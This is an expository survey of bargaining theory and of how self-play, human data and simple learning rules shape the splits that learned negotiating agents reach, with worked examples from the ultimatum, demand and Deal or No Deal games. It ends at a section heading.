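# How self-play and human data shape the bargaining strategies of learned agents

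## Bargaining games, ways of training, and how a strategy is judged

Bargaining agents are computer programs that negotiate, either on behalf of a person or for points in a game. They make and answer offers, and some also argue in ordinary language. A programmer can write an agent's rules by hand, or the agent can learn its policy, the rule it uses to choose its next offer, message or reply based on what it has seen so far. It can learn from records of how people bargained, from practice, or from both. It can practice against a person, a program that imitates people, or a copy of itself. Practice against copies is called self-play.

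How well a bargaining policy performs depends on its partner. A demand that a compliant copy of the policy always accepts may lead a person to walk away, and then both sides get nothing. The assessment also depends on the measure used, since a policy can win more from each deal and still close so few deals that it earns less overall.

### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes two individuals who could gain by cooperating in more than one way, where neither can affect the other without the other's consent. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 60 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to 100. A sale creates a surplus of 40, the total gain over having no deal, and the price determines how the two share it. If the talks fail, the seller keeps the lamp and the buyer keeps her money, an outcome called the disagreement point.

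A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal makes one side better off without making the other worse off. For the lamp, every price between 60 and 100 is Pareto-optimal. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out wasteful deals but doesn't determine how the two sides split the gain.

Nash wanted a rule that picks one deal, and he asked four things of it. No available deal may be better for both sides. If the two positions are mirror images, the two gains must be equal. Taking away deals that the rule would not have picked anyway must not change its choice. And the units in which either side's utility (a number for how much it values an outcome) happens to come must make no difference. Exactly one rule meets all four conditions, and it chooses the deal that maximises

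(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two sides' utilities from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. This deal is the Nash bargaining solution, and the quantity is the Nash product.

In his proof, Nash lets the bargainers agree on lotteries between deals, so the available outcomes form a convex set. He sets the disagreement point to zero and rescales both utilities so that the product-maximising outcome becomes (1, 1). No available outcome can then have u₁ + u₂ above 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the players and has one edge along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. The first two conditions leave only (1, 1) as the solution for that square. Cutting the square down to the original set removes only outcomes that the rule had not picked, so (1, 1)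 remains the solution.

The Nash solution can give bargainers unequal gains. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods such as a book and a ball, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. Nash assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. Learned agents usually lack at least that information, so analysts mostly use the solution as a benchmark after the bargaining is over.

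### Three games

The ultimatum game is the smallest bargaining game that anyone studies seriously. A proposer names a division, a responder accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, work through a version with a fixed number of indivisible units. A responder who cares only about her own units does better by taking one unit than by refusing it, so her threat to refuse it is empty. Economists exclude empty threats with a stricter form of Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own; in a subgame perfect equilibrium this also holds from every point the game could reach. With K units just two such equilibria exist. Either the proposer keeps all K, or the proposer keeps K − 1 and the responder gets one. (The plain Nash concept allows any division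 at all, which matters a good deal for programs that learn.)

People mostly do not play like this. *Modeling Bargaining* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005), a set of lecture notes, puts many experimental outcomes near an equal split or near two thirds for the proposer. It attributes the difference more to the assumption about payoffs than to the equilibrium concept, because many proposers care about fairness and many responders feel insulted by a low offer and prefer to reject it. An agent that has practised only against point-maximisers has never encountered this kind of rejection.

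Real haggling allows counter-offers. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, let two players take turns proposing how to split a pie of size 1, with no limit on the number of rounds but a cost to delay. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, expresses the cost: a slice that arrives one round later is worth only d times as much. Let s be the share that a proposer gets in equilibrium, and let both players have the same d. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later, and the prospect of s then is worth d × s to her now. The proposer must leave her that much and has no reason to leave more. So 1 − s = d × s, and

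s = 1/(1 + d).

When both players have discount factor d = 0.5, the first proposer gets two thirds. At d = 0.9 the share is about 53%, and it approaches one half as d approaches 1. If the discount factors differ, the first proposer's share is (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is the first proposer's discount factor, and greater patience can outweigh the advantage of proposing first. With d₁ = 0.8 and d₂ = 0.9, the first proposer gets only about 36%. In this model the players agree on the first offer.

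The outcome depends heavily on the bargaining procedure. Osborne and Rubinstein show in their notes that if there is a fixed last round and delay has no cost, whoever proposes last gets the entire pie. If delay is costly and only one side can propose, that side gets everything, however impatient it is. Under alternating offers with a shared discount factor, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the players become more patient, so at least one procedure leads self-interested players to Nash's rule.

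Both of these games have a single pie and no private information. Much of the work on learned bargaining uses a richer game, Deal or No Deal. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) provided the standard data for it. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the three types of item, and the whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. In the original version the players negotiate in free text. When one marks the talks as finished, each separately enters the division he or she believes they agreed on, and both score zero if the entries conflict. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score zero.

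In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) used a version without language, in which the players alternate concrete proposals for up to ten turns and score zero if no proposal is accepted. They estimate that even this version has about 1.3 × 10¹³ situations that the first player could tell apart, far too many to solve the game by listing them.

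In one example of the scoring, the pool holds one book, one hat and three balls. Player A values the book at 6, the hat at 4 and each ball at 0. Player B values the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2.

| Deal | A's points | B's points | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes book and hat, B takes the balls | 10 | 6 | 60 | 4 |
| A takes the book, B takes the rest | 6 | 7 | 42 | 1 |
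| A takes the hat, B takes the rest | 4 | 9 | 36 | 5 |

There are sixteen ways to divide this pool. Giving A a ball is wasteful because A scores nothing for it. That leaves four Pareto-optimal deals: the three in the table and the one in which B takes everything for 0/10. With a disagreement point of zero, the Nash product is highest at 10/6, while the gap between the scores is smallest at 6/7 among these four deals. These criteria lead to different deals, so anyone who calls an agent "fair" has to say which one they mean.

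The gap depends on the units. If all of B's values are doubled, the deals become 10/12, 6/14 and 4/18, and the first deal now has the smallest gap, while the ranking by product stays the same. The gap also doesn't account for waste. In the real exchange this case comes from, printed by Lewis and colleagues, a person played B and an agent that had practised against a model of people played A. At one point the person offered to take just the book and leave everything else. That deal is worth 4/3, so its gap is 1, the same as at 6/7, although both players would do better at 6/7. The agent insisted on the book and the hat and got its 10/6. The paper presents this as an example of stubbornness, which it is, but the final deal was also the Nash solution.

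### Ways of training

The simplest training method is imitation learning, which trains a policy to predict what people did in recorded games or dialogues. Lewis and colleagues gathered 5,808 dialogues between paid online workers and turned each into two training examples, one from each side's point of view. They then trained a neural network to give high probability to the words and final divisions that people had chosen. This training objective does not include the score. An imitator reproduces people's habits, including the bad ones, and may do something silly in a situation that the records do not cover.

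An imitator can also serve as a practice partner, in which case it is called a human model. The agent trains against it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when higher reward follows them. Because the human model does not change during training, the agent learns something close to a best response, the policy that gets the highest reward against that model. An agent described in a paper as "trained against humans" was nearly always trained this way. The risk is that the agent learns to exploit quirks of the model that real people do not share.

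The clearest side-by-side test of these methods comes from outside bargaining. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified form of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share one score. They trained two imitators on separate halves of their human data, using one as a practice partner for the agents and the other as a stand-in for people at test time. Because the imitators sometimes got stuck repeating a move, the team added a rule that made them take a random action when this happened. Agents trained by self-play scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the stand-in. Agents that had practised with the human model did much better with the stand-in, and plain imitators usually scored in between. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

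Self-play from scratch uses no human data. The policy starts out roughly random, and its partners are current or earlier copies of itself. Some versions keep a growing pool of policies. Li and colleagues, for example, repeatedly trained a new policy against a mixture of the earlier ones and added it to the pool. Self-play has produced superhuman play in Go, but Carroll and colleagues explain why that success need not carry over to games with a shared score. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a human mistake only helps the agent, which in their example scores 7 points instead of the expected 3. In a game with a shared score, an agent that relies on a perfect partner scores 1 instead of the expected 8. Bargaining has elements of both, since a person who misjudges an offer may give the agent extra points or cause the deal to fail.

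One compromise is to start self-play from human data by training an imitator, then having two copies of it practise against each other for reward. Once practice begins, nothing keeps them close to human behaviour. When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents, the agents' language drifted away from human language, so the researchers froze one agent. Papers don't always label training by what the agents practised against. Lewis and colleagues call their method "self play", but it belongs under best response to a human model because the partner is a frozen imitator.

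Anchored self-play counters the drift directly by adding a penalty for departing from a human model while the copies practise. This report gives the formula where it discusses the agents that play the board game Diplomacy. Lewis and colleagues used a looser form of anchoring. They made one imitation update after every four reinforcement updates, which also pulls the agent towards human play, although their agent trained with a frozen partner. Carroll and colleagues describe an earlier method, Observational Self-Play, that combines imitation with multi-agent reinforcement learning. It assumes that the people or agents it will meet have already settled into an equilibrium and that the new agent only has to join it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this holds for humans, who often don't play an equilibrium.

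The remaining option, practice with live people, is rare. People serve in this field mainly as sources of data and as test opponents. Lewis and colleagues note that the training partner could be a human, but they use a model. The main obstacle is probably the number of games that training requires. In the structured version of Deal or No Deal, one standard learner that Li and colleagues tried still lagged behind their search-based agents after 20,000 practice games against a self-play opponent. Their whole experiment pairing agents with people produced 547 games from 129 participants.

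### Measures

The first thing to look at is the average score, and there are two of them. One counts every negotiation and enters failures as zero; the other averages over completed deals only. The agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a valid deal, connects them. When no deal is worth zero,

average over all negotiations = agreement rate × average per deal.

Suppose two hypothetical agents each negotiate 100 times, and a failed negotiation scores zero. The soft agent closes 95 deals at 6 points each, and the hard agent closes 60 deals at 8 points each. The hard agent scores a third more per deal, but over all negotiations it averages 4.8 points to the soft agent's 5.7. It would need to close about 71 deals to match the soft agent. Its partners fare worse too, averaging 3.0 points if they get 5 from each deal. The per-deal figure also tends to leave out the hardest negotiations,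 because they tend to fail.

The Pareto rate is the share of agreed deals that are Pareto-optimal. It also excludes failed negotiations, and it doesn't measure how evenly the points are split, so 0/10 in the worked case counts as a success. Some papers add a Nash score. The score Li and colleagues report matches, to within rounding, the product of the two sides' average points. Taking the product for each deal and then averaging can give a different result. For example, a pair that alternates between 10/0 and 0/10 scores 25 by the first method and 0 by the second.

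Human results are a useful comparison for these numbers if they come from the same version of the game. In the free-text game of Lewis and colleagues, pairs of people agreed 80.1% of the time, averaged 6.0 points and reached Pareto-optimal deals in 76.9% of agreements. In the structured game of Li and colleagues, people closed 482 of 483 negotiations and averaged 6.93 points. An agent that agreed 90% of the time would therefore be above the human rate in the first game and well below it in the second. The rules and pay also differed. Players in the second game could not fail by entering conflicting deals, and they earned money for every point. Players in the first were paid a flat fee, with a small bonus for a maximum score.

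All these figures depend on the opponent, so researchers vary it. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to run the same training method several times from different random starting points, pair every resulting policy with every other, and put the scores in a grid. The diagonal holds each policy's score with its own training partner, and the average of the remaining cells is the cross-play score. If the cross-play score is much lower than the diagonal scores, the agents rely on private conventions. The games in that paper have one shared score, whereas in bargaining each cell needs a score for each side.

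Cross-play is popular because it takes few resources. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) argued in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that if agents trained by the same method cannot work with each other, they are unlikely to work with people. But agents that pass this test may still fail with people. The test also seems mild when only the random seed varies, since independent teams would write different code. Wolski and colleagues checked this for one method in one cooperative game and found that using different implementations made almost no difference, with scores of 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 across implementations. This result may not hold for bargaining games, such as those where agents divide books and hats.

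Testing an agent with a model of human players is closer to testing it with people, but these models also miss some of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recorded human games of Overcooked with games played by models of those players, and the models reproduced only part of the human behavior. The more careful studies therefore use several kinds of partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for instance, scored its Overcooked agents when they played with each other, with models that imitate people, and with 73 people.

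The harshest test looks for the worst opponent. Exploitability is how much an opponent can gain by training specifically against a fixed policy. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, a software library for research on games, build it from each player's gain from the best deviation:

δᵢ = uᵢ(best response of i, others unchanged) − uᵢ(current policies).

Say two players split ten coins in an ultimatum game and normally settle on 5/5. If the responder's policy is to accept any offer of at least one coin, a proposer who finds this out can keep nine, a gain of four. If the responder refuses anything under four coins, the proposer can keep at most six, a gain of one. In large games, nobody can compute the best response to a policy exactly. Timbers and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate exploitability*, freeze the policy and train a fresh agent against it by reinforcement learning.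 The agent's gain is a lower bound on what the best response would gain, since a better attacker might gain more.

In two-player zero-sum games, low exploitability is strong evidence that a policy is good, because an equilibrium policy guarantees the best possible worst case. It is much weaker evidence in bargaining. Osborne and Rubinstein describe an equilibrium of their two-unit ultimatum game in which the proposer demands both units and the responder rejects every proposal. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so exploitability is zero even though they never make a deal.

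## What theory says about learners that bargain with each other

Zero exploitability means much more in two-player zero-sum games such as chess and Go. The minimax theorem covers every finite game of this kind. As *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains, each player has an optimal policy, possibly randomised, that guarantees a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The optimal policies are also the Nash equilibrium policies, so a program that finds an equilibrium by playing itself needs no information about its future opponents for this guarantee.

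Equilibrium policies in these games are also interchangeable. If two training runs end in different equilibria of a game that is worth v to the first player, the first player from run A can be paired with the second player from run B and the result will still be v. This is because the first player's policy guarantees it at least v, and the second player's policy limits the first player to at most v. Each player therefore does as well as it did with its training partner, and neither could do better by changing its policy.

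*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that self-play provably finds the equilibrium when both players see everything, as in chess. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that self-play with search and a learned estimate of how good each position is reaches the game's value in the idealised case where the program stores every position separately. The method's success with real networks is an empirical finding.

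Self-play is harder when moves are hidden or simultaneous. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays rock too often trains its copy to play paper, which trains the next copy to play scissors, and the policies keep cycling. The average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, but the latest one doesn't, so a researcher who keeps only the final network may end up with one that is easy to beat. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker, uses the average for this reason. Its error shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many rounds. If a neural network replaces the full table of situations, part of the error may never go away.

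### A demand game

Neither property holds in bargaining, as a very small game shows. Two players each demand a whole number of points from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

Any two demands that add up to exactly 10 form a Nash equilibrium, because asking for more kills the deal and asking for less gives points away. Suppose training run A settles on demands of 7 and 3, and run B settles on 5 and 5. Within each run the policies are best responses to each other, their exploitability is zero, and they waste nothing. The cross-play grid looks like this:

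| | Second player from run A (demands 3) | Second player from run B (demands 5) |
|---|---|---|
| First player from run A (demands 7) | 7 and 3 | 0 and 0 |
| First player from run B (demands 5) | 5 and 3 | 5 and 5 |

Demands of 7 and 5 add up to more than the 10 points available, so there is no deal. Demands of 5 and 3 produce a deal but leave two points unclaimed. Partners from the same run share 10 points, while partners from different runs share 4 on average. There is also no longer a guarantee against unknown opponents. A player who demands 7 gets nothing from anyone who demands 4 or more, and no demand guarantees even one point, since the other player may demand all 10.

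A developer could let one policy play both seats, which *Reinforcement Learning* describes as the usual form of self-play for symmetric zero-sum games. If the policy can't distinguish the seats, it cannot settle on a 7–3 split. It could settle on 5 and 5, but it could also demand 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7. Against such a partner, demanding 3 always earns 3, demanding 7 earns an average of 7 × 3/7 = 3, and no other demand earns more, so this is also an equilibrium. Both copies demand 7 in an average of 16 out of 49 games, so about a third of their negotiations fail, and each copy averages 3 points instead of the 5 it would get from an even split.

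An equal split seems the obvious solution when two sides are dividing a whole number of identical points, but it is less obvious when they value things differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) uses the term "asymmetric bargaining problems" for games in which reasonable principles pick different deals, and warns that agents trained separately may follow incompatible principles. The pool of one book, one hat and three balls from the previous section is an example. If player A's policy had learned to maximise the Nash product, it would insist on the book and the hat, while a policy for player B that had learned to keep the scores close would insist on the hat and the balls. The talks would fail because both want the hat, even though each policy follows a principle that many people would call fair. The paper finds that policies able to play by more than one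 norm do better, and notes that the problem doesn't arise in purely cooperative games. Separate training runs have also disagreed in the board game Diplomacy.

In some general-sum games, self-play policies do work against unfamiliar opponents. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) proves this for games that can be approximated by a set of constant-sum games between pairs of players, provided a stability condition also holds. With only two bargainers, the total payoff would have to be nearly constant. In the demand game it can be anything from 0 to 10, so the result gives little assurance there. Self-play can also fall short in zero-sum games with more than two players. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) tested several self-play methods on two small symmetric games of this kind. None reliably secured an equal share in the worst case, and in one of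 the games the equilibrium they reached could depend on the starting policy.

### Learning from payoffs alone

If equilibrium leaves the split open, something in the learning process has to settle it. Economists studied this with very simple simulated learners in the 1990s. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, gave each player a number for every available strategy, its propensity. A player who uses strategy k in round t and earns x updates only that strategy:

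qₖ(t + 1) = qₖ(t) + x.

The probability of choosing a strategy is its propensity divided by the sum of all propensities. The learner has no information about the rules or the other player's payoffs.

In their simplified ultimatum game, the proposer demands between 1 and 9 out of 10, and the responder chooses the highest demand to accept. Each player's propensities initially sum to 10. If they are all equal, every strategy has an 11% chance of being chosen. A proposer who demands 7 and gets it adds 7 to that strategy's propensity, which raises its probability to 48%. A responder who accepts a demand of 9 earns only 1, which raises the chosen strategy's probability to 19%. Proposers therefore learn faster from moderate deals than responders learn from bad ones. Learning slows for both players over time because the sum of propensities keeps growing, so each new payoff changes the probabilities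 less.

Roth and Erev compared three games in which the subgame perfect equilibrium gives one player all or nearly all of the gain.

- In the ultimatum game, the proposer should demand almost everything.
- In the market game, several buyers (usually nine) bid for one object and the seller takes or refuses the highest bid. The buyers should bid the price up until the seller has everything.
- In the "best shot" game, two players contribute in turn to a public good. Only the larger contribution counts, but each pays for his or her own. The first should contribute nothing and the second four units, for profits of $3.70 and $0.42.

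People had played all three games for ten rounds with changing opponents. In the market game, 40% to 70% of bids were at the highest feasible prices by round ten. In the best shot game, the perfect equilibrium was the most common outcome by then. In the ultimatum game, play stayed far from it. The most common demand in round one was 500 out of 1,000 tokens in all four countries. In round ten it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 600 in Israel, and demands in Japan peaked at 550 and 600.

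The simulated learners behaved in much the same way. From random starting propensities, they approached the perfect equilibrium of the market game within a few hundred rounds, and first movers in the best shot game usually learned to contribute nothing. The ultimatum game depended on the starting point and on small print in the learning rule. One version dropped any strategy whose probability fell below 1%. Another gave 5% of each payoff to neighbouring strategies and shrank all propensities by 0.1% per round, so that old experience faded. After 100,000 rounds, the most common demand in 100 runs of each was:

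| Most common demand | Runs, rare strategies dropped | Runs, experimenting and forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 36 | 0 |
| 6 | 23 | 0 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 |
| 8 | 17 | 80 |
| 9 (perfect equilibrium) | 5 | 12 |

Roth and Erev ran five simulations for a million rounds each, and the forgetful learners reached a demand of 9 in all five. But up to about 10,000 rounds, the versions were hard to tell apart. They conclude that this intermediate period deserves more attention than long-run behavior, because people never play the same game a million times.

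They then set the starting propensities from what people in each country had done in the first two rounds, and had ten simulated proposers and ten simulated responders practise on each other. This is close to starting self-play from an imitator, because the human data fixed where learning began and no simulated player played against a person. In the typical Israeli simulation, the most common demand rose from 5 to 6 by about round four, as it had among the Israeli players within ten rounds. In the typical Slovenian simulation, it was still 5 after 1,000 rounds. The learning rule was identical, so differences in early behaviour were enough to produce the differences between countries. The data cover only three games, and the researchers call part of their interpretation speculative.

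### Why proposers give up first

The mechanism is easier to see in a game with only two offers. A proposer divides 10 points and may offer either 1 or 5. Responders always accept 5, so offering 5 earns the proposer a certain 5, while offering 1 earns 9 if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise. If responders reject the low offer with probability r, it earns the proposer 9(1 − r) on average, which is more than 5 only when r is below 4/9. A responder who rejects the low offer loses just 1 point. The proposer has much more at stake and so learns faster. Once proposers stop making low offers, responders can no longer learn that accepting them earns more than rejecting them.

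Whether that happens depends on a race between the two sides. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, model such races with the replicator dynamics, a set of equations from biology in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. (Several simple learning rules lead to the same equations.) Let x be the share of proposers who offer 5 and y the share of responders who accept 1. For the game above,

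dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5 − 9y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

The factor 1 − x in the second line is the share of proposers who still make low offers. As that share shrinks, responders face less pressure to accept them.

A fairly small difference in responders' starting behaviour can decide whether proposers end up offering 5 points or 1. The outcome is easy to calculate because, along any path, the share x of proposers offering 5 stays proportional to y⁵(1 − y)⁴, where y is the share of responders who accept 1. Suppose half the proposers start by offering 5. If two thirds of responders reject the low offer at the outset, proposers abandon it while 56% of responders would still reject it, and learning stops there. If only 60% reject it at the outset, the share of proposers offering 5 climbs to about 78%, but by then enough responders have learned to accept 1 that the low offer again earns proposers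 more, and eventually every proposer makes it.

An obvious objection is that low offers never vanish completely in practice. Some proposers experiment or make mistakes, and every such offer teaches responders a little. Gale and colleagues took this seriously and added noise to both populations. In their full model the players divide 40 units, and a proportion δ of each population learns as if it were playing some other game:

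dxᵢ/dt = (1 − δ) xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄) + δ (θᵢ − xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the share using strategy i, πᵢ is that strategy's payoff, π̄ is the average payoff and θᵢ is the chance that a confused player picks i. When all strategies started out equally common and there was no noise, offers settled at 9 out of 40, a little over 20%. With noise, the final offer depended on which side was noisier. With 1% of proposers confused, it was 9 when 10% of responders were confused, 7 when 1% were, 3 when 0.1% were, and 1, the perfect equilibrium, when 0.01% were.

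Noise in proposers' choices keeps some low offers occurring, so responders learn to accept them, while noise in responders' choices keeps some refusals occurring, so proposers learn to be careful. In a two-offer game that Gale and colleagues solve exactly, the generous outcome survives small amounts of noise only if responders are at least about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. For offers of 1 or 5 out of 10, the same calculation gives a factor of about 18. They argue that responders should be noisier because learners take less care when little is at stake, and a responder facing tiny offers has almost nothing at stake. When they let the noise depend on the stakes in this way, runs from the uniform start ended at an offer of 9 under all sixteen parameter settings they tried.

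The paper rightly cautions against emphasising its 20% figure, which depends on how responders make mistakes, how the population starts out and how gradually it learns. If confused responders tend to accept very little, offers end up lower. In runs where every proposer began by offering at least 10, a population of responders who all began by accepting 3 or more ended up receiving 3, while one that began by insisting on 10 usually received 10. If responders switched to the best reply at once, however small the gain, they would accept every positive offer and the generous outcome would disappear.

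The same arithmetic explains why the best shot game came out differently. Contributing nothing earns the first player $3.70 if the second player then contributes and zero otherwise, while contributing four units earns a safe $0.42. Free-riding is therefore the better choice if the second player contributes more than about 11% of the time. In the two-offer ultimatum game, a low offer is the better choice only if it is accepted more than 55% of the time. The second player must therefore refuse far more often in the best shot game to deter the first player. Refusing has even less effect in the market game, because a buyer who won't bid high loses to another buyer.

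None of these learners has a preference for fairness. Gale and colleagues suspect that people often start talking about fairness only after their behavior has settled. As evidence, they cite a laboratory version of the demand game in which experimenters first steered groups of people towards different claims. The groups settled on different claims, which were very good predictors of what their members later called fair. People may also bring real preferences about fairness to bargaining, but these results make a program's refusal of low offers weak evidence that it has learned a principle of fairness.

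A sensible-looking improvement to the learning rule can change the split. *Does Reasoning Enhance Learning?* (Vriend, 1996) considers a proposer who tries every possible offer equally often against a responder who accepts everything. Plain reinforcement favours offering nothing. Vriend then lets the proposer reason that a responder who accepted an offer would also have accepted any larger one, and reinforces those larger offers as though the proposer had made them. Larger offers are therefore reinforced more often. With a cake of size 6, the most reinforced offers become 2 and 3, near an even split. The inference is correct, but it leads the proposer to give away more even though the responder would accept an offer of zero.

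### What no-regret learning guarantees

The results so far concern particular learning rules. Computer scientists have a guarantee that covers a whole class of them, and it uses the notion of regret. After n rounds, a learner's regret per round is

(payoff of the best single action in hindsight − payoff actually earned) / n.

A no-regret algorithm drives regret per round to zero or below, whatever the opponent does. Hartline (2026) reviews several in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. The best known, exponential weights, raises the probability of an action by a constant factor for each unit of payoff the action would have earned. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, its expected regret per round after n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / n). For the demand game, with eleven demands and payoffs up to 10, this bound is about 0.3 points per round after 10,000 rounds. The algorithm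 requires the payoff that every demand would have earned. Versions that use only the payoff of the chosen action also drive regret per round to zero or below, but they need more rounds.

When all players have no regret, their average play forms a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws one past round at random and tells each player to repeat their action from that round. The record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better by committing in advance to one fixed action. This condition is exactly equivalent to no regret because the same inequalities define both. In two-player zero-sum games, every such record also gives Nash equilibrium play, which is why no-regret self-play works for poker.

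In bargaining, the no-regret condition excludes very little. Every split of the 10 points satisfies it, and so does alternating between 7/3 and 3/7. The policy that randomises between 3 and 7 also satisfies it, even though a third of its negotiations fail. Even two players who always demand 10 have no regret, because any other demand would also have earned nothing against a demand of 10. Well-designed algorithms are unlikely to get stuck there from an even start, but the no-regret guarantee doesn't rule it out.

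The guarantee also applies only to average play. Hartline gives a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which two players who always answer each other's last move cycle through six outcomes forever, even though their average play settles down. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time, so no learning rule can offer the stronger guarantee of reaching one quickly in every game.

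Regret also leaves out how the opponent would have responded to different play, which matters in negotiation. It measures how much more another action would have earned against the opponent's actual past moves, but a negotiator who had been tougher from the start might have faced a softer opponent. A clever opponent can exploit this limitation to steer some no-regret learners.

### Unequal splits between equal agents

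Because so many splits are stable, two equally able learners can end up with very different shares. Kamp and Fish (2024), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, prove this for a model of wage bargaining in which a firm and a candidate divide a surplus of 1 and neither has a better claim to it. Both use an algorithm called Follow the Regularized Leader. In each round it picks the strategy that would have earned the most so far, minus a penalty for distance from a fixed reference strategy. (Anchored self-play uses a similar penalty.)

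In the one-round game, the proposer makes an offer while the responder sets the lowest share it will accept. The learners converge to a Nash equilibrium in which the responder's share is the smallest of three numbers: the proposer's first offer, the responder's first threshold and the responder's reference threshold. If these are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the responder's share settles at 0.3. The split is equal only when the smallest number is one half.

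The range of outcomes is wider with two rounds, where the responder may refuse and make a counter-offer, and a deal in the second round is worth 90% as much. In Kamp and Fish's example, which uses a grid of 20 steps, the proposer always opens with an even split. A responder that starts out willing to accept almost nothing, and plans a counter-offer that gives everything away, ends up with 5% of the surplus. One that starts out insisting on nearly everything, and plans to offer almost nothing back, ends up with 95%. If the players moved in turn and reasoned backwards from the last round, both responders would get 90%, because the threat to refuse and then take everything would be credible.

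The proofs hold only under narrow conditions. They need a particular form of penalty, a high learning rate, a fixed rule for breaking ties, and feedback on what every strategy would have earned. For two rounds they also need certain starting strategies, although in simulations the learners converged from every start that Kamp and Fish tried, typically to unequal splits. Kamp and Fish also prove that the algorithm has no regret, but for a different penalty and a much lower learning rate than in the convergence proofs. The paper shows that learning can create inequality between equals, but not how often this would happen with the algorithms that firms use.

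A designer can also steer the outcome. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, study learners who hold a belief about the other players, play a near-best response to it, and regularly test it against what they observe. A learner replaces a belief that fails the test, and may also experiment with a new belief after a pass, especially when its payoff is low. As these experiments become rare, play spends nearly all its time at approximate equilibria that are as good as possible for the least satisfied player, because that player is the most likely to disrupt an equilibrium. If all the learners react to low payoffs in the same way, this favours the worst-off player, which in the demand game means a split of 5 and 5. If one learner is built to be harder to satisfy than the others, the process favours that learner instead. These results describe the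 very long run, and the proof gives no useful bound on how long that is.

### From small models to neural networks

These results can't predict how large neural agents will behave. The simulated learners choose from a short list of strategies and store a separate number for each. A network uses the same weights for all its decisions, so training it on offers of 5 may make it more or less likely to accept an offer of 1, even if it hasn't seen one for a long time. In Roth and Erev's simulations, learners that had stalled at moderate demands eventually took nearly everything once a little spillover between neighbouring strategies was combined with slow forgetting.

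It is also unclear which time scale applies to a trained program. Roth and Erev had good reason to look at the first thousand rounds, because their subjects played ten. A program may practise for millions of games, and nobody knows how to convert updates of a propensity into updates of a network's weights. Gale and colleagues expect play to reach the perfect equilibrium in what they call the ultralong run, but they argue that people make generous offers because they never get that far. A neural agent might get there, or it might stop well short, since training usually ends when the engineers run out of budget or the score stops rising.

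The noise in neural training also comes from other sources, such as random sampling of actions and settings that reward exploration. The argument for generous offers assumes that responders make more mistakes when the stakes are low, and engineers don't usually choose these sources of noise to produce that pattern. The models also leave out free text, hidden values and negotiations in which one deal affects the next. They do suggest that a learner's starting point can affect its behavior for a long time, which is relevant to any agent first trained to imitate people. But they can't show what a network has learned from thousands of human dialogues, or how much of that remains after training for reward.

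The theory does give researchers a reason to run certain tests. A single training run that ends in an even split is weak evidence about the method, because the next run may end in a split of 7 and 3. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs, would expose such differences. Researchers can also present a trained responder with low offers that its partners stopped making early in training. If it rejects them, it may only have had too little practice with such offers to learn to accept them. A few thousand more training games against a proposer that makes low offers would show whether the rejections last.

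## Agents trained only against other agents, with structured offers

Neural networks can learn to bargain without data from human negotiations. The agents in this section exchange formal offers instead of sentences, and they trained only against scripted programs, copies of themselves or other learning agents. Researchers later tested some of them against people.

### The same learner with different partners

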